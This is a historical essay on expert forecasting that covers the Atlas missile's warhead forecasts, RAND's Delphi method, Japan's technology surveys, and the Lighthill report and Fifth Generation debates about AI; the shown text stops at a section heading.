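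On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, with a force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. The device weighed 82 tons, so no missile could carry it. But in March 1953 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could have a force of one million tons of TNT. That was about 50 times the power of the warhead first planned for Atlas, the ballistic missile programme that the Air Force had begun at Convair in 1951.

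The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power. The cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so a missile with the new warhead could miss by 3.7 times as much and do the same damage at the aiming point:

1,500 feet × 3.7 ≈ 5,500 feet, or a little under one nautical mile

The committee that von Neumann chaired the following winter went further and recommended allowing misses of at least two, and probably three, nautical miles (12,000 to 18,000 feet), or eight to twelve times the old limit. The larger blast accounts for a factor of 3.7 in this increase. The remaining factor of two to three came from lowering the standard itself, which the Air Force could have done for cities without the hydrogen bomb. But commanders with only a few weak bombs had good reason to insist that each one land close.

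The warhead's weight mattered as well as its blast, because each extra pound of warhead adds many pounds of rocket and fuel. The planned warhead could now shrink from 3,000 pounds to 1,500. Bernard Schriever, the general who later ran the Atlas programme, told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas flew with three engines and weighed about a quarter as much.

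### Trevor Gardner's committee

Trevor Gardner, who had run his own electronics firm, became special assistant for research and development to the secretary of the Air Force in 1953. He already advocated ballistic missiles, and had warned in a magazine article that March that the Soviet Union might build them. In May, after Schriever had visited von Neumann at Princeton, Gardner did the same. Gardner and Schriever then asked the Scientific Advisory Board's panel on nuclear weapons to confirm von Neumann's forecast. In October the panel, which von Neumann chaired, backed it.

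The air staff wanted the board to review the missile programme as well. Gardner instead got approval for an independent committee, known by its code name, Teapot. He made von Neumann chairman and chose ten other scientists and engineers from Caltech, Harvard, MIT, Bell Labs and industry. Gardner later recalled choosing them hoping they could influence sceptical officers. He turned down RAND, MIT and Caltech for technical support because they were too close to the Air Force, and hired a new firm. Its founders, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, both sat on the committee.

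The members divided into three groups, one each for Snark, Navaho and Atlas, with von Neumann leading the Atlas group. After the other two groups reported, he summed up in "masterly fashion", as member Lawrence Hyland remembered it, and persuaded the committee that Atlas was the most likely to succeed.

In its report of 10 February 1954, the committee recommended the looser accuracy requirement and the lighter warhead. It also wanted a new agency to take over management of Atlas from Convair, and expected a working weapon in six to eight years. Two days earlier, Bruno Augenstein of RAND had reached similar conclusions and forecast a missile before 1960, although Gainor gives his accuracy figure as only 3,000 feet. On 1 March, a test in the Pacific showed that a hydrogen bomb could use solid fuel, without the heavy cooling equipment of the 1952 device, and the explosion was almost three times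 as powerful as predicted. On 19 March, the secretary of the Air Force ordered the service to go ahead with Gardner's $1.5 billion plan. Fear that the Army might otherwise take over the missile had helped persuade the generals.

The Teapot Committee nominally pooled its members' judgment through discussion, and on some matters it actually did so. Von Neumann wanted to warn strongly of a Soviet lead, but the intelligence was limited and the other members insisted on milder wording, so he had to put his "grave concern" in a separate statement.

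The warhead forecast was different because everything else in the report depended on it and most of the support for it led back to von Neumann. He had made it with Teller, chaired the panel that confirmed it, and then chaired the committee that relied on it. Augenstein had briefed that committee in December, before either report appeared, so his agreement was not independent. If the light warhead had proved impossible, they would all have been wrong. The committee might have tested von Neumann's view better if its members had first answered separately and anonymously, as in RAND's Delphi surveys.

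But von Neumann was right, and he knew more about the subject than almost anyone who could have outvoted him. The strongest check on his forecast was the March test, which did not depend on anyone's reputation.

### Did Bush delay the missile?

A Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, flew about 4,000 miles in August 1957. Atlas first flew its full range on 28 November 1958, covering more than 6,000 miles, and the Air Force declared it operational in September 1959. The forecasts can be checked against these dates.

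| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, August 1945 | A V-2-type rocket may never exceed 1,000 miles | Wrong within 12 years |
| Bush, December 1945 | A 3,000-mile rocket is impossible "for many years" | Almost 12 years to the R-7's flight, 13 to that of Atlas |
| Eaker, March 1947 | Five years, with an effort like that for the atomic bomb | Nobody made the effort then; Atlas took 4 years 8 months from approval to full range |
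| Chidlaw, May 1947 | No tangible results for 8 to 10 years | 11½ years to full range |
| Teapot Committee, February 1954 | Operational in six to eight years | 5 years 7 months |
| Augenstein, February 1954 | Operational before 1960 | September 1959 |

The pessimistic forecasts of 1947 look fairly accurate. Guyford Stever, who served on the Scientific Advisory Board, wrote in *In War and Peace* (2002) that the Air Force's estimate of at least ten years was "not a bad estimate". But the forecasts helped bring about the outcome, since the Air Force cancelled the rocket because of them.

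The case against Bush is that his authority delayed American work on long-range missiles by years. In a picture caption in Schwiebert's history, the magazine's editors state flatly that Bush and other leading scientists were wrong about ICBMs. Schwiebert was the official historian of an Air Force command, which had an interest in showing that its generals had listened to the scientists. Still, some evidence supports the charge. Bush headed the boards that coordinated military research from 1946 to 1948, and in 1948 he advised the secretary of defence that long-range missiles would be a waste. Gainor thinks money was so short that Bush had to do little more than state his criticisms to discourage the work.

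But Bush's boards could not overrule the armed services, and he complained that they had no authority "over anything". The generals who stopped MX-774 had their own reasons. They also kept spending more on Snark and Navaho than the official priorities justified, which they probably would not have done if they had been following Bush. The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it had no figure like Bush and also did not formally approve an ICBM until 1954.

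Gainor defends the other reading, that a long-range missile made little sense as a weapon until the hydrogen bomb arrived. Bush's 1949 argument supports this, because it rested on the scarcity of atomic bombs and no longer held once bombs became plentiful and far more powerful. The Soviet case counts against Gainor's reading, because Soviet engineers began the R-7 without knowing that light hydrogen warheads were possible, and built a rocket big enough for a heavy one. The R-7 flew before Atlas but was a worse weapon.

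Bush's 1949 argument was therefore mostly right about the weapon, and his 1945 estimate of "many years" was reasonable. But he wrongly treated a distant date as a reason to do little in the meantime. Guidance and re-entry would take years of research whenever the work began, and the whole MX-774 project, including its three test rockets, had cost about $1.9 million.

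## The Delphi method, from RAND to Japan's national surveys

The Teapot Committee formed its view of the light warhead in meetings that von Neumann chaired. By then, RAND researchers had tried the Delphi method, which did not use meetings. Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant who later worked on the best-known Delphi study, explains their reasoning in his history of the method. Experts, especially when they agree, are more likely than laymen to be right about their own field. But that advantage can be lost in a meeting if the loudest person prevails, or if people will not take back an opinion they have stated in front of colleagues.

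One RAND project of the time combined the tips of horse-racing handicappers to see whether a composite could do better than any one of them. Handicappers made good subjects because they publish forecasts every day and the results arrive within 24 hours. RAND's main questions were about the military potential of future technology, and forecasts about that could not be checked so quickly.

### Seven experts and the atomic bombs

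In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND ran the first Delphi experiment, on a question much like the one Cherwell had answered for Churchill in 1942. They asked how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms output. *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology site heise online, lists the seven panel members as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

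In the first round each expert answered alone and anonymously, and the answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the later rounds as questionnaires "in depth" with controlled feedback of opinion in between. By the end the answers ranged from 167 to 360, and the highest was about twice the lowest, compared with 100 times in the first round.

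Some of the original spread probably came from people reading the question differently, which feedback can correct. But nobody can know whether the final range was closer to the truth than the first, because no such attack took place. RAND also kept the report secret for ten years, so outsiders could not examine the reasoning. The exercise's more modest advantage over Cherwell's memorandum was that anyone who saw the first round knew that seven competent people could differ a hundredfold, whereas Churchill received one set of figures and had to wait for Tizard to object.

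### Gordon and Helmer's fifty-year forecast

Delphi became widely known through Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which contained forecasts up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, but half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

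The science panel first listed 49 inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. In the next round, members divided their probability for each item among a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of happening. The panel's forecast was the median of those years. The organisers then announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items, picked 17 of the other 39 to pursue, and asked members whose estimates were far from the majority's to explain why. The last questionnaire presented the majority opinion alongside the dissenters' reasons.

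On the chemical control of hereditary defects, for example, the median forecast moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 51 years to 20. Some dissenters had thought such control would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene in an embryo they could not reach.

The table gives eight of the study's dated forecasts.

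| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In place by 1969 |
| Contraceptive pill or other cheap, simple birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill had been on sale in America since 1960 |
| Automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to score |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not by 2000 |
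| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| Some control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors treated an inherited immune disorder with gene therapy by 2000 |

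The gene forecast was very accurate, but four of the eight forecasts had not come true even by the date when three-quarters of the panel had given them at least an even chance. Panelists also gave the year by which they were 90% sure, which was on average 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. At that ratio, a panel that expected fusion power in 1986 would have been 90% sure of having it by about 2004, but no fusion plant was selling electricity then.

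The forecast about IQ tests shows that a panel can move away from the truth as it reaches agreement. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer blamed the wording, so they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only answering printed questions, and the median moved to 1990, with a range of 1984 to 2000. Language models that could read such a test and do well on it arrived in the 2020s, within the earlier range but after the end of the final one.

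Almost all members of the same panel thought automation would make unemployment a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought governments could prevent the worst. When the panel rated ten remedies, it put creating new kinds of employment and retraining people near the top, and laws to protect household and service jobs at the bottom. The measures the members considered desirable were also the ones they considered effective and likely. This may be because people prefer remedies that work, or because the members' hopes influenced their forecasts.

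Sometimes a whole panel made the same error. The space experts agreed closely on events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable at the time. The panel forecast a permanent base on the moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Both forecasts failed when funding fell after the moon landings, and further rounds could not have helped. The population panel forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Its members had expected birth control to spread faster than it did, and their projection lay entirely below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Steady growth of 2% a year, close to the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel came.

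Other parts of the design were better than much of what governments receive today. The weapons panel gave two dates for most systems, one if current policy continued and one if the government launched a crash programme. For more than half the systems, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the remaining time by at least half. An official could see how much each date depended on her own decision, which neither Bush nor Chidlaw had spelled out about the rocket. The war panel gave numerical probabilities: 10% for another major war within ten years and 20% to 25% within 25. No such war occurred, although a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 20% was the right number.

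Nobody seems to have checked every forecast in the study. Gordon's history mentions a 1970 review, which came too early to judge many of the forecasts, and adds his own, which he calls cursory. He lists 13 forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, psychotropic drugs and more reliable weather forecasts, and five as "big misses". All 13 come from the science panel's list, and he ignores the predicted dates. For instance, he counts automatic translation as a success, although the panels expected it to be enhancing world communication by 1984. His misses don't include the moon base or ocean farming, which the study expected to supply a fifth of the world's food by about 2000.

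RAND's own look back, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), is similarly informal and contains one error. It credits a single panellist with the idea of controlling gravity and lifting enemy troops off the ground. In the 1964 report, the science panel as a whole gave gravity control a median date before 2100, and Gordon and Helmer suggested what an army might do with it. They were surprised that the panel had not rejected gravity control outright. A median date is a poor way to record the view that an idea is nonsense, especially after the panellists who hold that view have dropped out or been outnumbered.

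### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known individual forecaster of the same years was Herman Kahn, a strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Time's essay *The Futurists* presented his "scenario writing", in which he dramatised alternative futures, and RAND's Delphi as rival forecasting methods. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Kahn's biographer called "the fundamental text" of futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

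Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100 forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained trend in computing, in which falling costs and rising capability reinforced each other. Forecasters who followed that trend were very likely to be right, while those in medicine or defence had no similar trend to follow.

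Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker that reviewed the list, puts the share that came true at about 45% on Albright's scoring. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the items. If that is read as a 90% probability for each, their Brier score is

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. They were not hopeless at picking technologies, but they were badly overconfident.

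This 45% can't fairly be compared with Gordon's 13 hits and five misses to show that Delphi did better, and Gordon's leniency in grading his own work is only one reason. A median date in the RAND study is an even bet. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of its items should have arrived by their median dates, so a 50% success rate would have been a perfect result. The same rate was a bad result for Kahn and Wiener, who had called everything on their list very likely. The two lists also contained different items, and a list full of computing would have raised either side's score. Kahn also worked with a co-author and drew on his institute's research, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test an individual against a group.

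A proper comparison of the two methods would have put the same questions, with the same dates, to Kahn and to the panels, and used the same judges to score both. Without that comparison, the RAND study still has one clear advantage for officials: it shows how far the experts disagreed. For an event 36 years away, the middle half of the answers ranged, on average, from 24 to 60 years ahead. Kahn and Wiener gave a single deadline, the end of the century, for everything.

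### Japan's surveys

Governments soon adopted the method. The CIA's science directorate finished *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* in August 1971. That same year, the Japanese government published its first national technology forecast, and it has published another about every five years since. Yokoo points out in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that Japan is the only country with an unbroken series. Its forecasts are therefore the best material for checking how well large expert panels forecast technology.

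The Science and Technology Agency ran the first four surveys. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), now part of the education and science ministry, has run them since the fifth, in the early 1990s. Committees of specialists in each field draw up the topics, and the organisers then send experts two rounds of questionnaires asking when each one will be realised, up to 30 years ahead. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* had 108 topics on materials and processing alone.

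Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the spread of answers by five years for about half. If experts tend to be too optimistic, the shift to later dates was probably an improvement, though a small one.

Japan's surveys are meant to help the government decide what to support. *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (Kondo and Hiromatsu, 1997) calls them a basic tool for planning research policy and notes that Germany and Britain had recently started similar ones. The eleventh survey aimed to identify fields the government should promote, according to *Research on Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Forecasting* (2023), a report by the Institute for Future Technology, the Tokyo research body that carried out part of the survey.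 A chart in Japan SPOTLIGHT (2015) places the surveys alongside the Science and Technology Basic Plans, the government's five-year research programmes, but the matching dates do not prove that a median forecast ever changed a ministry's decision.

Later surveys put less weight on dates. NISTEP added written scenarios and studies of social needs. The tenth survey, in 2015, started from the problems the country wanted to solve and asked which technologies might help.

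About 20 years after each of the first five surveys, experts judged whether each topic had been realized. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Technology, 2011) gives the results.

| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (judged in 1989) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (judged in 1994) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
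| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the forecasts are usually said to have come true, but that figure depends heavily on including topics judged only partly realised. Judges considered an average of 19% of topics fully realised over the five surveys, and the share fell from each survey to the next. The experts may have got worse or chosen harder topics, or the judges may have become stricter. Judges can also disagree about what counts as partly realised. If a topic describes a treatment in general use and only a few hospitals offer it, one judge may call it partly realised and another not realised at all.

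These percentages also do not measure accuracy as a Brier score does. The judges checked after 20 years whether each topic had been realised, not whether it had been realised when the panel expected. Some topics had forecast dates 25 or 30 years away, so a "not realised" verdict could be consistent with the forecast. A survey that stuck to safe topics would also score well, even if a ministry learned nothing new from it.

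One of the 1964 respondents had objected that a published forecast can cause or prevent what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer firmly rejected the idea that their own answers might change history, and they were probably right about a RAND paper. But the Japanese government runs its surveys to choose what to fund, and funding can affect whether a forecast comes true. The surveys' record is therefore as hard to interpret as that of the forecasts behind the cancelled American rocket.

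Newer checks rely less on memory. When NISTEP commissioned a review of the 1990s surveys, the assessors had to look for public evidence that a topic had been achieved, and they sent experts a questionnaire only when no objective evidence would settle the matter (Institute for Future Technology, 2023, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*).

*Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* is more critical, citing numerous failures in the Japanese government's technology forecasts. Many Japanese companies, for example, had to leave the smartphone market early, and critics blamed the lack of a national vision of how important smartphones would become. The paper argues that such failures have made officials so anxious about being right that they cling to past successes. Any system that grades itself on the share of its forecasts realised runs a similar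 risk, because the easiest way to raise that share is to stop forecasting anything surprising.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

By the 1970s Delphi's popularity had drawn critics. The most thorough attack came in 1974, when Sackman judged Delphi by the standards psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires and concluded that it was scientifically unvalidated. He would keep it only as an informal exercise for prompting ideas. *Should we trust the oracle?*, a 1977 paper, reported on a study that asked participants in a 1969 Delphi to review their forecasts. It found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many participants were thoroughly disillusioned.

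His main charge was that the consensus is false, and that the organisers produce it themselves, because people who see that most of the panel disagrees with them tend to move towards the majority whether or not they have learned anything. The 1964 study gives him some support. On the repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, but members had come and gone between rounds, and the organisers had rewritten many of the questions. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they could not tell what had caused the narrowing. They argued, though, that a Delphi puts less pressure on people than a meeting does, because they get only a summary instead of facing oratory and a visible majority.

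Gordon and Helmer also anticipated most of the other objections. A panellist complained that a median works against the forecaster with an extreme view, who may be right. They replied that such a forecaster could give reasons, which the rest could accept or reject, but admitted that in practice they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons. This matters to an official choosing between pooled judgment and a single expert such as von Neumann. If the only panellist who understands a subject writes one line of explanation and the other 14 skim it, the median will barely reflect his forecast.

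Sackman also criticised Delphi's vague questions, and the defence on this point was weak. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their own questions were ambiguous. They had asked for a specific date for gradual changes, such as the automation of management, and precise wording would have needed legalistic phrases that might put respondents off.

Sackman also objected that organisers had no repeatable method for choosing experts, and that in many studies experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers. As a remedy, Gordon and Helmer proposed that respondents rate their own competence on each question, but such ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy. Rating respondents by their past accuracy would have required short-term questions with known outcomes, like those that forecasting tournaments later supplied.

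More broadly, Delphi's defenders argued that critics were comparing the method with perfection. Gordon and Helmer wrote that governments will plan decades ahead in any case, so the alternative is casual guesswork, to which the same objections apply "with even greater force". *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, similarly argued that planners should judge a forecast by whether it helps them tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. That is reasonable, but it does not show that Delphi works better than simpler ways of asking the same people.

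Experiments can test that. Dalkey began a series at RAND in 1968 in which groups of students answered factual questions whose answers he could look up. Anonymous feedback made the group's answer more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make it worse. Other researchers ran studies of their own, and Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, added up the results:

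| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging answers that people gave once, alone | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first row matters more for Sackman's charge, because conformity alone would have left the pooled answer about as good as before, but the answer usually improved. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win 12 or more of 14 decided studies less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary discussion is weaker, because five or more wins out of six would happen by luck about 11% of the time. Both calculations treat the studies as independent and equally sound, which is generous to them.

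Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, in which a group still meets but follows rules about who speaks and when. They also warned that the laboratory version of Delphi differs greatly from the original. Experimenters mostly used students instead of specialists, asked almanac questions, and fed back a median without anyone's reasons. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the conditions that mattered. So the counts are decent evidence that a second anonymous round improves a group's guess about a fact, but much weaker evidence that it improves a forecast, such as one of fusion power in 1986. In that case the panel has no fact to remember, and its members may all have read the same optimistic timetable.

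## The Lighthill report and the Fifth Generation alarm: two verdicts on AI

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, asked one man, the mathematician James Lighthill, for a general view of artificial intelligence, rather than surveying experts as RAND and the Japanese government were doing. Lighthill had never worked on AI, and his pessimistic report came out in 1973. Ten years later a Japanese plan for intelligent computers alarmed the American and British governments. The best-known person raising the alarm was the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

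### Two months of reading

The council asked because applications for AI grants were rising and the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that the council doubted that AI researchers were delivering the results they had promised. The Edinburgh department, which the council had helped set up with a large grant, was also quarrelling over computer time and administration. Its director was Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker.

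Lighthill held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and had made his name in fluid dynamics. He agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that he worked 39 days at £12.60 a day, so the council paid £491.40 in fees for the report.

Choosing an outsider made sense, since the people who knew AI best were applying for the money. But Lighthill was not neutral. Agar shows that the council steered him at the outset, and that throughout his career he had believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. That belief made him likely to be hard on a field whose central work had no immediate use.

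Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* is an online copy of the council's 1973 "paper symposium", which contains the report and the published replies to it. Lighthill named about fifty people whose writings or comments had helped him. Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States was spending at least twenty times as much on AI as Britain. Michie also asked why Lighthill had not looked at the robot when he visited Edinburgh.

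The council's own long-range panel of computer professionals, which reported to its Computing Science Committee, had already recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented part of AI. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist turned AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought the panel had grouped an "unlikely assortment of subjects" for no good reason, so its support for AI was not obviously better argued than Lighthill's doubts.

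### Three categories and an explosion

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. Category B was everything in between. He called it "building robots" and also a "bridge", because he thought it was justified only by what it could contribute to the other two. He judged that Category B had failed as a bridge, and that AI was therefore probably not a single field.

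Lighthill's map closely resembled one that Michie had drawn in a 1965 report for the same council, which showed two large areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken the picture from Michie, directly or indirectly.

His technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* choices at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, it has to examine

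*n* × *n* × … × *n* = *n*ʳ paths.

With 30 choices at each step, roughly what a chess player has, there are 810,000 possible paths after four steps and about 656 billion after eight. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only about two steps further, because two more steps multiply the number of paths by 900. Lighthill therefore did not expect the general methods that AI researchers had tried in the 1950s and 1960s to succeed on faster machines.

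He found that programs did succeed when given a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes a compound with 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL's stored chemical theory, applied to one kind of measurement, cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one.

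Lighthill concluded that the evidence was encouraging for programs of that sort and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones. He closely examined one counter-example, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He admired it, but noted that a large computer had only just managed slow conversation about a tiny world, and argued that a bigger world would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

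### The replies and the televised debate

The council printed four comments. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He wrote that most of AI's new concepts and programming languages had come from this research, and that without it the other two categories would run short of ideas and trained people. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called AI a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Longuet-Higgins also mostly agreed with Lighthill, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for the part worth doing.

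Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight. In the same way, he wrote, a robot was test equipment for a theory of intelligence that did not exist yet.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, similarly argued in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories had no place for the study of problem-solving itself, whether by a brain or a machine. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually called a device that reduces it a "heuristic". "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," he wrote. He then criticised his own field at some length, for papers that reported what a program had done without explaining how it worked, and for inventors of general schemes who had published predictions with specific dates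 and been wrong.

In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The title suited Lighthill because it focused the debate on a robot that nobody could show the audience. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had left Edinburgh for Bristol, spoke against him. McCarthy's notes, preserved as SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin with the complaint that Lighthill had not recognised the study of intellectual mechanisms "even as a proposition to be refuted".

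### What 67 specialists expected

A pooled forecast was available at the time. Michie's February 1973 article in *Nature* includes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as roughly evenly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

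So about two-thirds of the specialists, like Lighthill, did not expect human-level AI in the twentieth century. Lighthill had contrasted his view with letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought an all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s, but the poll suggests that these scientists were at the optimistic end of the field. A minister who read only Lighthill would have thought that the specialists were wildly overconfident and that the outsider had corrected them.

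McCarthy was more careful than either. In an April 1972 letter to Michie, held in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1972), he wrote that programs could probably be made more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. His forecast has no date, so it cannot be scored, but an official could see from it that the timing depended on those discoveries.

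AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the poll's middle answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022. No computer matched an adult across the board that year, though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. As of 2026, AI systems outperform specialists at many kinds of mental work but still fail at some things that adults find easy, so the error was small for a 50-year forecast.

### Did the report cause the cuts?

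Several accounts blame the report for a collapse in AI research. Bushell calls its impact "seismic" and says funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. Chilton Computing's editors describe a massive loss of confidence in the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. Bundy (2019), a researcher who joined Edinburgh in 1971, goes furthest in the talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blaming the report for drastic cuts across the world.

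The cuts mainly affected the central research that Lighthill had put in category B. Edinburgh broke up its AI organisation in 1974 and moved Michie into a small unit of his own, and work on its assembly robot, Freddy, stopped. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year. But AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, and neither Bushell nor Chilton Computing gives a figure for the money lost.

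The claim that the Lighthill report cut AI funding worldwide is weak. American funding fell in the 1970s, but for separate reasons. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use, and the department's research agency was disappointed with its speech-recognition projects. In May 1973 eleven American researchers wrote to the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, to protest the report, which suggests they saw it as a danger to British research rather than their own.

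The report probably mattered a good deal in Britain, but the council was already worried about the cost of the American computers. The Edinburgh department was already breaking up too, since Gregory had left in 1970 and the university had considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI in his reply to Lighthill, wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away. A council that wanted to refuse Michie could have found reasons in that reply as well as in the report.

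Lighthill also forecast that category B research would lose prestige, and then funding, because of its failures. His own report helped bring this about in Britain, so the field's decline there is poor evidence that he judged the research correctly.

### Japan's plan for the 1990s

In his report, Lighthill had praised a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly because it tied research closely to an industry. Japan's next big programme was the opposite of what he had recommended. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese planners told foreign guests about a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, converse and translate. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the project, and a new institute, ICOT, began work on it in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi.

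A large committee that had been meeting since 1979 wrote the Fifth Generation plan, so it was closer to an expert panel's forecast than to an individual's. The plan was also unusually specific, calling for machines that could translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, and recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 95% accuracy. They would do this by logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces the answers. The planners aimed for 100 million to one billion logical inferences, or steps of deduction, per second, when computers of the time performed tens of thousands.

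In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck told American readers that Japan had made it a national goal to lead the world's computer industry by the second half of the 1990s. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of a nation's wealth and that the United States would lose its lead unless it responded. They allowed that the Japanese might reach only some of their targets, but argued that even partial success could be enough. The American responses they listed included creating a national laboratory for "knowledge technology" and, with no sign that they were joking, becoming the first great farming society of the post-industrial age.

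Feigenbaum was well placed to get a hearing. He had helped build DENDRAL, the program Lighthill admired, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded his laboratory for years. He took the warning to the House science committee himself. He also had a commercial stake, because he had recently co-founded two companies, IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge, that stood to gain if governments and firms bought expert systems like DENDRAL.

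Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a critic of AI, attacked the book in the *New York Review of Books* that October. But nobody seems to have asked a group of computer scientists, separately and in advance, how likely the Japanese were to reach each of their targets. The targets had numbers and dates, so they would have made good questions for a forecasting tournament.

### Strategic Computing and Alvey

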